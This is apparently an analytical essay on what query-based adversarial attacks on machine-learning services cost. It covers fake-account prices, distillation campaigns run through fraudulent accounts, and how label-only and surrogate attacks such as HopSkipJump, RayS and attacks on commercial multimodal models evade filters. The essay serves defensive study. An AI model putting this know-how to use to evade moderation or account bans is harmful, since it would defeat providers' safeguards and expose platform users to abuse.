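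The attacks in that test may have been weaker than the originals. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' versions never succeeded against Blacklight either, while Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) observe that more advanced attacks have repeatedly broken earlier defences. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Azad, Rice and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses even in recent stateful defences whose designers had claimed 100% robustness. The $540 could therefore be much too high once someone adapts an attack to this defence.

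## Fake accounts and what they cost

Closing an attacker's accounts does little to hinder the attack if new accounts are cheap. In the 2019 test of stateful detection, one Boundary Attack used up 288 accounts. Those would cost $14,400 at $50 each, but less than $30 at ten cents each. The actual price depends on what the provider requires of new customers.

### The Sybil problem

Sybil identities are accounts that one party controls but presents as different users. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term in the context of peer-to-peer networks, where many computers share work without a central server. Such a network often gives the same task to several computers to limit the damage one dishonest machine can do, but this fails if a single machine is posing as all of them.

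Douceur asked how a member of such a network could tell, without relying on a trusted authority, whether two identities belong to different participants. The only direct test is to give them a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can pass as $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each one, and there is no limit on the number of identities. Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically prevent the attack without a central authority to vouch for identities.

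The provider of a hosted model acts as a central authority because it decides who gets an account, but it still needs a way to tell applicants apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive and slow in a large system, and the authority must also revoke lost and stolen identities.

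Each account has its own query allowance, so a per-account limit restrains an attacker only if accounts are expensive. Most providers settle for requiring something that is expensive to obtain in bulk, such as a phone number.

### What goes into an account

The cost of a fake account is what the attacker must pay to pass the provider's checks. A provider can ask for a phone number that receives a code, a valid payment method or an identity document. It can also treat an account with more suspicion if it is new, has no record of normal use or comes from a network address with a bad history.

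Phone verification has the best price data. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* announced an index that tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. The index covers more than 500 platforms and every country, and accompanies a paper in *Science* by Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. These are the average prices for the year to July 2025:

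| Country | One phone verification |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Elsewhere, sellers can charge a few cents because one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Douceur's point about timing applies because the platforms don't all check a card's number at the same time, so the same card can pass every check in turn.

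Earlier studies found similarly low prices. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 bulk merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The typical price was $40 per 1,000, or four cents each, according to an article published by Canada's federal police, the RCMP. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from the trade, which is roughly 3 to 11 million accounts at four cents each.

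A year later, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, listed prices for the separate parts of a fake account. A webmail account cost 0.5 to 0.8 cents, paying a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated sign-ups) cost 0.07 cents, and a network address cost about one or two cents a month, for a total of less than three cents. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times more than ordinary ones, so the phone check was then the main expense. But the paper also examined 4,695 purchased Google accounts and a random sample of 300,000 more, and found that criminals widely exploited free internet phone numbers, which undercut the cost the check was meant to impose.

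The 2013 price isn't directly comparable with the Cambridge prices because Thomas and colleagues bought finished accounts, while the Cambridge index lists the price of a single step in opening one.

Buying a verification doesn't guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. Much of the difference was due to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. If a supplier charged $0.26 for every attempt, each success would cost $1.24 at the lower rate and $0.29 at the higher one. The researchers don't report what these two suppliers charged or whether they refunded failures. The attacker can also lose the use of a network address, since some platforms ban the address after a failed registration.

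A successful verification yields only a new account with no history, and most paid services also require a payment method. The index doesn't price payment methods, identity documents or a record of normal use, so for a platform that requires a phone check, the index's prices are closer to a minimum than to the full cost of an account.

### The effective price of a query

Suppose that the provider charges a fee $p$ for each query, that an account costs $a$, and that it makes $m$ queries before the provider bans it. Those $m$ queries cost $mp + a$ in total, so the effective price of one query is

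$$p + \frac{a}{m}$$

If some accounts last longer than others, $m$ is the average. The next table applies the formula to Google's fee of $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The cheap account costs $0.29, the price of one successful American phone verification in the example above. The expensive account costs $50, an assumed price for an account that also needs a payment card, an identity document and a few weeks of normal use.

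| Queries before a ban | 1,000 queries, cheap accounts | 1,000 queries, dear accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | $7.19 | $982 |
| 670 | $1.93 | $76 |
| 10,000 | $1.53 | $6.50 |
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $2.00 |

Accounts cost the attacker more than query fees do when $m$ is below $a/p$, which is 193 queries for the cheap account and about 33,000 for the expensive one. Only the ratio $a/m$ matters, so catching accounts after half as many queries raises the attacker's costs as much as doubling the price of an account. Early detection alone isn't enough, because a provider that bans cheap accounts after 51 queries, as the 2019 detector did, still adds only about half a cent to the cost of each query.

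The fee can differ from the list price. With a flat monthly subscription, each extra query is free until the account reaches its limit, so the subscription counts towards $a$ and $p$ is zero. If the attacker uses a stolen card, somebody else pays the fee. Any prepaid credit lost in a ban also counts towards $a$.

Resale prices give a rough upper limit on the total cost. An attacker who buys from a reseller pays one price, which has to cover the reseller's accounts and fees. At a tenth of the list price, a reseller would take in 42 cents for 670 queries like the $0.00625 ones in the earlier GPT-5 example. If it had no other income, it would lose money by spending more than that on an account that lasted for 670 queries. According to Anthropic, some resellers also earn money by saving their customers' conversations and selling them to AI developers.

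### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest published counts of fake accounts come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It attributed to them over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

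The companies allegedly got access through grey-market resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

Anthropic didn't report what the accounts cost. At $0.29 each, 24,000 accounts would cost about $7,000, and at $50 each, $1.2 million. If every exchange had cost as much as the GPT-5 example, the fees would have come to $100,000. So the accounts could have been a minor expense or by far the largest one.

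In June, Anthropic told American senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the Alibaba total to over 151 million exchanges between May and July and reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February.

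Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said their targets also included GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory said the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

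China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, covered the June accusation for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. (In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.)

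Distillation is common, but that doesn't resolve the complaint about fraudulent accounts. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the counts of exchanges and accounts are its own. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using technical evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata, but it hasn't published most of that evidence. The advisory supports the general accusation, but its summary gives the scale only as millions of exchanges.

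### Why 670 is not an account's lifetime

The average of 670 exchanges per account doesn't mean that Anthropic typically banned an account after 670, because many accounts may still have been working when the count ended. If only 6,000 of the 24,000 had been banned by then, Anthropic would have banned one account for every 2,700 or so exchanges. An account would then last for about 2,700 exchanges on average, assuming each exchange carried the same risk of a ban. If Anthropic instead banned all 24,000 at once, the average would mainly reflect how long it took to find the network.

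The network that ran 20,000 accounts at once also mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If Anthropic left those requests out of its count of 16 million, the accounts made more queries than the average per account implies. Running so many accounts at once lowers that average even if none are banned, because each account handles less of the traffic.

Averages from individual campaigns vary widely:

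| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million | Nearly 25,000 | 1,160 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 850 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
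| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI), reasoning extraction | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |

On Alibaba's busiest day, its accounts averaged more exchanges than the accounts in the February case averaged in total. The February average combines very different campaigns. Moonshot made over 3.4 million of the 16 million exchanges with only "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account.

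The average is still useful for estimating what a finished campaign cost. If the attacker bought 24,000 accounts and got 16 million exchanges from them, the accounts cost $a/670$ per exchange, however long each one lasted. At $0.29 an account, that is 0.04 cents. The cost is lower if the attacker can keep using the surviving accounts or shares them with other customers.

### What makes accounts more expensive

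A provider can raise $a$ by checking identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a customer who has to verify must present an original government photo ID, not a photocopy, scan or digital ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. The process usually takes less than five minutes, and at that rate 24,000 checks would take less than 2,000 hours. An attacker would find it harder to supply a document, and possibly a matching face, for each account.

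However, Anthropic doesn't require the check of every new customer. It asks for one when a customer uses certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks or when it sees signs of abuse. According to its September report, it bans accounts that fail. An attacker who is asked for a check can switch to another account, so a check that comes only after suspicion can't cost the attacker much more than a replacement account. Against cheap accounts, it works like an early ban, which lowers $m$ but leaves $a$ unchanged. To raise the cost of every account, the provider would have to check everyone before granting access.

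Even a universal check wouldn't stop an attacker who uses other people's accounts. Anthropic says fraudulent networks also rely on stolen login details and API keys, whose owners may be legitimate customers who would pass any check. The survey of Sybil defences warned about this problem of stolen identities.

Governments can make phone numbers more expensive. Min reported in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* that the Cambridge researchers believe regulating SIM cards and enforcing ID checks would help curb the market in fake accounts. But strict rules in one country don't help a provider that accepts numbers from many others. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show their users' numbers, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local one. Verification costs a worldwide average of $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram, compared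 with $0.10 on X and Instagram, where an account registered abroad works just as well. An attacker who only wants answers from a model can also use a number from abroad, and will probably buy one from the cheapest country that the provider accepts.

Query limits on new accounts force the attacker to buy more accounts. Alibaba's busiest day involved nearly 3 million exchanges and over 3,500 accounts. If the provider had allowed new accounts only 100 queries a day, the same traffic would have taken about 30,000 new accounts. At $0.29 each, the bill would rise from about $1,000 to $8,700, which would hardly stop a large company. At $50 each, it would rise from $175,000 to $1.5 million. The joint advisory recommends a more selective approach, with providers looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

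Linking accounts can raise the cost much more. Suppose that the provider detects an account once every $m$ queries and can then identify and ban $k$ accounts that belong to the same attacker. Each detection now costs the attacker $ka$ instead of $a$, so the effective price becomes

$$p + \frac{ka}{m}$$

If there is one detection per 10,000 queries and 100 accounts are linked, 1,000 queries cost $4.40 with cheap accounts, up from $1.53, and about $500 with expensive accounts, up from $6.50.

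Linking accounts can work on a large scale. Thomas and colleagues used what they learned from their purchases to build a classifier that identified several million Twitter accounts the merchants had already sold, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one by one. The advisory recommends comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because the companies it accuses spread their traffic among these services.

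Attackers can prepare for such bans by keeping spare accounts. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. The loss would have been about $1,450 at $0.29 per account and $250,000 at $50 per account. Linking accounts is therefore much more effective when they are expensive.

A provider can also make the answers less useful. In October, Anthropic reported that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest in early results, according to EconoTimes. If the same number of queries therefore yields between a tenth and a hundredth as much usable data, that data becomes 10 to 100 times as expensive, whatever the accounts cost. This helps much less against evasion than against copying, because an attacker attempting evasion may need only a label.

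### The burden on honest users

All these measures also affect honest customers. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. This is almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months in the page's January edition (Anthropic, 2026). At the new rate, Anthropic bans as many accounts in about nine hours as were involved in the February case.

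Customers filed 398,000 appeals in the same half-year, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. That is 10.6% of the appeals but 0.4% of the bans, and the share of bans that were mistaken could be well above or below 10.6%. Some honest customers don't bother to appeal, so some mistaken bans go uncounted. But the operator of a thousand fake accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban, so honest customers are probably overrepresented among those who appeal.

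As with stateful detection, even a low error rate can affect many honest customers. A provider with 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fake ones might use a detector that catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 22,800 fakes and 10,000 honest accounts. Banning them all would cost the attacker about $6,600 in cheap accounts and lock out 10,000 honest customers. If the provider asked for a five-minute identity check instead, those customers would spend about 830 hours on it in total, and most could keep their accounts.

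*Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* makes the same case for social networks. Deleting every suspected fake isn't workable when many of them belong to real users, whereas a challenge such as a phone confirmation lets those users recover their accounts. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it announced its ID policy. The check was for a small group of flagged customers and was meant to let them appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (June 2026).

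An identity check is a minor inconvenience for customers whose documents the provider accepts. In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported complaints from people who had verified with Russian documents and then lost their accounts. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause.

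Since 12 November, Anthropic's policy has depended on where customers are and who owns their company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. A Russian or Chinese passport doesn't by itself show that its holder lives in an unsupported country. Some customers reported losing their accounts after verifying with Chinese passports, while others kept theirs. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the checks shut out people entitled to use the service.

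## What fewer queries save an attacker

A more efficient attack can lower the attacker's query fees, the number of accounts needed or the waiting time, depending on the target. It doesn't lower the fixed cost, which is mostly skilled work such as choosing a method, getting it to run and finding out how the target behaves. That work may cost more than everything else combined if the attacker wants a single adversarial example, but an attacker who wants ten thousand can spread the cost over all of them.

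### Fees on a paid service, accounts on a platform

A paid moderation service charges the same for every query, flagged or not. If the attacker wants $n$ adversarial examples and needs an average of $Q$ queries for each, including queries spent on failures, the total cost is

$$C_{\text{paid}} = F + npQ + wT$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost, $p$ is the fee per query, $T$ is the time the attack takes and $w$ is what each day of waiting costs the attacker.

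A social network that filters its users' uploads charges nothing for them but closes accounts. With $a$ for the price of an account and $A$ for the number of accounts, the cost is

$$C_{\text{platform}} = F + aA + wT$$

An attacker faces one of these bills or the other. Adding Google's query fees to the accounts lost under Facebook's rules would describe a service that doesn't exist. (A paid provider that bans suspected attackers does impose both costs, but the ban then depends on how soon it detects the attack, as in the effective price above.)

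On a platform, an account is used up when it reaches either the permitted number of violations, $V$, or the number of uploads it can make in the time available, $M$. The attacker therefore needs

$$A = \max\left(\frac{n\,Q_{\text{flagged}}}{V},\; \frac{n\,Q}{M}\right)$$

accounts, rounded up. Violations run out first if the filter flags more than a share $V/M$ of the queries. Suppose that a platform allows seven violations and 50 uploads a day, and that the attacker has three days. Then $V/M$ is 7/150, or about 5%. All the standard label-only attacks in the earlier table are far above that, since the filter flags at least half of their queries.

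For stealthy attacks, the total number of queries can matter more than the number flagged. The flagged queries of the stealthy hybrid based on HopSkipJump would use up 88 accounts, but uploading all of its roughly 1.13 million queries in three days would take more than 7,500. The original HopSkipJump needs only 137 accounts under the same ℓ2 limit, so reducing flagged queries by about a third makes the attack require over 50 times as many accounts. An attacker with only 88 accounts would need more than eight months to upload the queries.

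### HopSkipJump and RayS in dollars and accounts

The table compares two label-only attacks under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using the median counts from Debenedetti and colleagues. The fee is Google's $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The two lower account prices are average phone verification prices from a University of Cambridge index, $0.08 worldwide for some of the cheapest platforms and $0.26 across platforms in the United States. The $50 account price is the same assumption as before.

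| | HopSkipJump | RayS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 3,591 | 328 | 3,263 |
| Fees on a paid service | $5.39 | $0.49 | $4.90 |
| Flagged queries | 1,789 | 244 | 1,545 |
| Accounts, at seven violations each | 256 | 35 | 221 |
| Accounts at $0.08 | $20 | $3 | $18 |
| Accounts at $0.26 | $67 | $9 | $57 |
| Accounts at $50 | $12,800 | $1,750 | $11,050 |

This is only an illustration, because it applies query counts from a laboratory classifier to hypothetical services. A real filter might take more queries to evade, and phone verification is only part of the cost of an account. If setting up each account took two minutes of work at $5 an hour, the 221 extra accounts would cost another $37 in wages.

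RayS needs 11 times fewer queries, a large improvement by research standards. On a paid service, it saves an attacker less than $5 per picture. At 10 queries a second, it also saves about five and a half minutes.

The saving grows with the number of pictures. For 10,000 pictures, RayS would save an attacker about $49,000 in fees on a paid service. On a platform, it would save 2.2 million accounts, worth about $177,000 at $0.08 each. Buying that many accounts might also raise their price. The Cambridge researchers found that sellers keep millions of verifications in stock for countries such as Britain and the United States, so an order of that size would take up a large part of the supply. They also found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp before national elections, probably because of higher demand.

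Expensive accounts have the same effect for a single picture. If each account costs $50, the better method saves an attacker over $11,000, and the attacker might give up without it.

Strict limits matter even when queries are free. Microsoft's free allowance of 5,000 images a month is enough to attack one picture with HopSkipJump or 15 with RayS. On a platform that allows 50 uploads a day, one account would need 72 days to attack a single picture with HopSkipJump and seven days with RayS, even if the platform never penalized the account for violations.

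### When skilled work costs more than the queries

A better method may take extra work to set up. If it adds $\Delta F$ to the fixed cost and saves $s$ on each adversarial example, the attacker breaks even after $\Delta F / s$ examples. Suppose switching from HopSkipJump to RayS takes a programmer eight hours at $50 an hour, or $400. On the paid service, the attacker recovers that cost after 82 pictures. On the platform, it takes 23 pictures if accounts cost $0.08 each, seven if they cost $0.26, and one if they cost $50.

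Published code shortens this work but doesn't remove it. Debenedetti and colleagues note that many attacks need substantial changes before they work on a real service, which accepts only images with 8-bit colour values. Laboratory versions often measure the distance to the decision boundary in steps far smaller than the smallest possible difference between two such images.

A 2021 contest gives some evidence of how people balance work against queries. Contestants altered ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, so that seven detection models would miss them. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, each page that evaded a model earned one point, and the organisers ranked tied teams by the number of queries. Four of the nine participants got the full 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

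At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the most efficient of these four would cost $14.49 less than the least efficient. Based on the organisers' own tests, a full score would probably take a few days of intense effort. Three eight-hour days at $50 an hour would cost $1,200, about 80 times as much as the queries the winner saved.

The team with the fewest queries also wasn't the fastest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found that the winning team was the last to submit its solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team's 288 additional queries would have cost 43 cents, which a real attacker would gladly pay to finish sooner. (The order of submission doesn't reveal how many hours each team worked, though.)

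The ranking rule made queries more valuable in the contest than they would be on a cheap commercial service. One group of contestants wrote on the security blog Securelist that they had considered copying the models and attacking the copies. They gave up the idea when they saw that the leader had needed only 343 queries, because collecting enough answers to make the copies would have taken too many. They relied on expertise and "pure chance" instead. An attacker paying only $1.50 per 1,000 queries might well have copied the models to save work.

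Query fees may be a bigger problem for researchers than for attackers, because a researcher needs many results and earns nothing from them, while an attacker may need only one. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems used only three to five pictures because of the expense. They tested 200 and chose RayS because it could find small changes within 500 queries. At Google's fee and the laboratory query counts, one run over 200 pictures would cost about $1,080 with HopSkipJump and $98 with RayS.

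### Attackers who can choose easy targets

The calculations so far have treated every picture as equally hard to attack. In *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, Suya, Evans and Tian argue that this exaggerates the cost for an attacker who needs some successes but doesn't care which. One of their examples is medical insurance fraud, in which any altered scan that fools the model might bring in money.

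One test used 500 CIFAR-10 pictures of cats that the attacker wanted a model to classify as ships. AutoZOOM, a version of the ZOO attack that needs fewer queries, averaged 4,263 queries per picture and stopped after 10,000 on any one picture. It failed on about 180 pictures, which used about 1.8 million of the 2.1 million total queries. The successful attacks averaged about 1,000 queries each.

An attacker who could recognise the hard pictures in advance would save most of the queries. Suya and colleagues started with the cat pictures to which the model already gave the highest score for "ship". Getting 50 successes from the 500 pictures this way took 3.7% of the queries that a random order would take. It took 1.5 times as many queries as a perfect order, which an attacker could know only after attacking every picture.

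At the averages above, an attacker who tried pictures in random order would need about 333,000 queries for 50 successes, or $500 at Google's fee. The rule reduces this to about 12,300 queries, or $18. Scoring all 500 pictures first takes one query each, which adds 75 cents if the 3.7% doesn't already include those queries. The attacker then pays less than 40 cents per success, which is the most that any further reduction in queries could save.

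The advantage is smaller when the attacker has fewer pictures to choose from. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) tried a similar approach on ImageNet. It took over 70% fewer queries than a random order to get ten successes from 100 pictures. An attacker who wants all 100 gains almost nothing from the order, because they still have to attack the hard pictures. Someone who wants to spread one particular video or disguise one particular face has no choice of target.

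The rule also requires knowing which cat images the model scores highest as ships. A service that returns only labels doesn't reveal this, so the attacker would have to estimate it with a surrogate model.

### Moving the work to a surrogate

A surrogate saves more queries when adversarial examples made on it fool the target more often. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, 63.6% of targeted examples made on a group of surrogates fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but only 3.4% fooled the ImageNet model.

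When an example didn't fool the target, Suya and colleagues started a query-based attack from that altered picture instead of from the original. The next table gives the average number of queries per success for targeted attacks on ordinary models. NES is the score-based method of Ilyas and colleagues. The last column uses Google's fee.

| Images | Attack | Starting from the original | Starting from the surrogate's example | Reduction | Saved per success |
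|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 77% | $1.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 69% | $1.13 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32% | $21.40 |
| ImageNet | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | 23% | $6.55 |

The smaller percentages save more money, because the ImageNet attacks were so much more expensive to begin with. (Suya and colleagues say that the cost fell by at least a third for every attack on an ordinary model, which their ImageNet results don't quite support.)

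Surrogates helped much less against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial examples. Starting from an adversarial example made on an ordinary surrogate reduced queries by less than 4%. Surrogates with similar training to the target reduced them by 20% to 32% but worked less well against ordinary models. An attacker may not know which kind of model the target is, and finding out also takes queries.

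Even a poor surrogate can make attacks cheap for an attacker with many interchangeable pictures. At a success rate of 3.4% and one query per picture, a success takes about 29 queries, which cost about 4 cents in total. The best attack in the table needs 14,430 queries, or $21.65, for a success on ImageNet. But the surrogate attack also requires about 29 pictures per success and the computing power to alter them all.

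Results like these complicate claims that a new method saves queries. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, added surrogates to a query-based method that was initially weaker, which overturned another paper's claim of better results. An attacker who already has good surrogates may therefore gain little from a method that looks much more efficient when tested without them.

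### Paying for 121 queries or none

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, measured how much querying the target helps an attacker who has good surrogates. They attacked commercial language models that accept images. An attack counted as successful if the model's description of an altered picture was similar enough to its description of a different, chosen picture.

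The paper tests two versions of its method. Both first find which parts of the picture matter most to a model's description, then use local surrogates to compute the change to the picture. One version finds these parts with 121 queries to the target. The other sends the same 121 queries to Qwen3-VL, an open model that the attacker can run locally, and sends nothing to the target until the picture is finished.

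| Target | Fees for 121 target queries | Success with target queries | Success without | Fees per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.154 | 97% | 93% | $3.84 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | $0.207 | 85% | 81% | $5.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.213 | 70% | 64% | $3.55 |

The last column divides the fees for 100 pictures by the number of extra successes. Against Claude, for instance, $21.30 in fees brought six more successes. Attackers who need one particular picture might pay 21 cents to raise their chances from 64% to 70%. Those who can use any picture would do better to skip the queries and alter a few more pictures.

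The benefit of the queries is also uncertain. The version with target queries did better on all three models, but each test used 100 pictures and the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. Increasing the number of queries to 361 per picture hardly helped, with success rates of 96%, 87% and 71%.

Local computation also costs money. The version without target queries used 15.15 hours of GPU time for 100 pictures, or about nine minutes each. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is 30 cents a picture, more than the fees for 121 queries to any of the three models. Most of that time is spent computing the change to the picture, which both versions have to do. Querying the local model takes about 2.7 minutes a picture, or 9 cents, so using it instead of the target saves only 6 to 12 cents a picture.

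The success of an attack without target queries also depends on the target. An earlier surrogate method, M-Attack, succeeded on 96% of pictures against GPT-5 but only 9% against Claude. It took 1.1 minutes of computation per picture, so an attacker interested only in GPT-5 would have little reason to use the newer method.

The success rates are high partly because the test was lenient. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/255, twice the limit in the comparison of HopSkipJump and RayS. At 8/255, the version with target queries succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-5, 46% against Gemini and 5% against Claude. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also counted a fairly loose match between descriptions as a success. Human judges mostly agreed with those decisions, but raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the success rates to 69%, 59% and 31%.

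A surrogate attack can still lead to violations on a moderated platform. Debenedetti and colleagues call such attacks perfectly stealthy because the attacker sends the target nothing while preparing the picture, but the filter still flags the finished picture if it fails. If 64% of pictures succeed, an account with seven permitted violations lasts for about 12 successes. If 3.4% succeed, a single success uses up about four accounts.

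### Results that an attacker can reuse

Some attacks produce a result the attacker can reuse. The cost per use is then $F/k + c$, where $k$ is the number of uses and $c$ is the added cost of each. A scammer who posts the same altered advertisement 1,000 times pays about half a cent per post for the HopSkipJump queries that produced it, so switching to RayS would save less than that per post.

A surrogate can also be reused, but training it may take many queries. Suppose training takes 100,000 queries ($150) and each picture then takes ten more. The surrogate becomes cheaper than attacking the target directly with HopSkipJump after 28 pictures, but cheaper than using RayS only after 315. Efficient direct attacks therefore make training a surrogate less attractive.

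One adversarial example may also work on several models, which lowers the cost per target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 pictures by hand to the ordinary web versions of the three models and reported 92% success. That figure is probably not typical, because the pictures were a selection and the method averaged 79% success in the main test without target queries.

An attacker can reuse a picture until the provider changes the model or blocks copies of the picture. An attacker who has to start again every week pays for the queries each time, so a more efficient method saves money every week.

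### What real attackers do

If attackers choose the cheapest way to reach their goal, few should bother with thousands of queries when a simple trick works. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* examines data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the paper examined 100 evasive pages and found techniques known for decades. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the case, lists easy manual edits to company logos, such as blurring, and reports that other parts of the security company's system caught the pages even when the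 visual model missed them.

Edits like these take little time and no queries, so even RayS, with its 328 queries, would take an attacker more effort. But the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would leave out any attack that made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence.

Real systems can also make query-based attacks harder than laboratory models do. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Researchers who count queries in the laboratory assume that each one gets a clear answer, but the filter's final decision draws on several layers and doesn't come immediately, so an attacker may not learn which change to a message made the difference.

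*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, researchers attacked real products without criminal purpose, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker would probably want. So a demonstration on a commercial service isn't evidence that criminals find the attack worthwhile.

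More recent papers add less new evidence than their dates suggest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cited Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search for incidents. Intrusion detectors are also an unusually poor target for query-based attacks, because outsiders can't normally query them.

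An attacker can make many queries without computing gradients, for example by using RayS or by trying random changes and keeping the best. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients therefore doesn't quite show that they make few queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection about gradients in a similar way, by modelling an attacker who picks candidate changes at random but otherwise follows the same strategy.

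The lack of reports may also reflect poor detection. A successful adversarial example gets past the filter by definition, and if the change is small, people who see the image have no reason to report it. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) spent ten months studying phishing messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies. The researchers knew about these messages only because recipients had reported them, so the study would have missed any that recipients didn't notice.

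This objection is stronger for surrogate attacks than for attacks that use thousands of queries. A surrogate attack may leave only one unremarkable picture in the provider's records, while HopSkipJump leaves thousands of nearly identical ones. A provider could find these if it looked, but providers rarely publish what they find. Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

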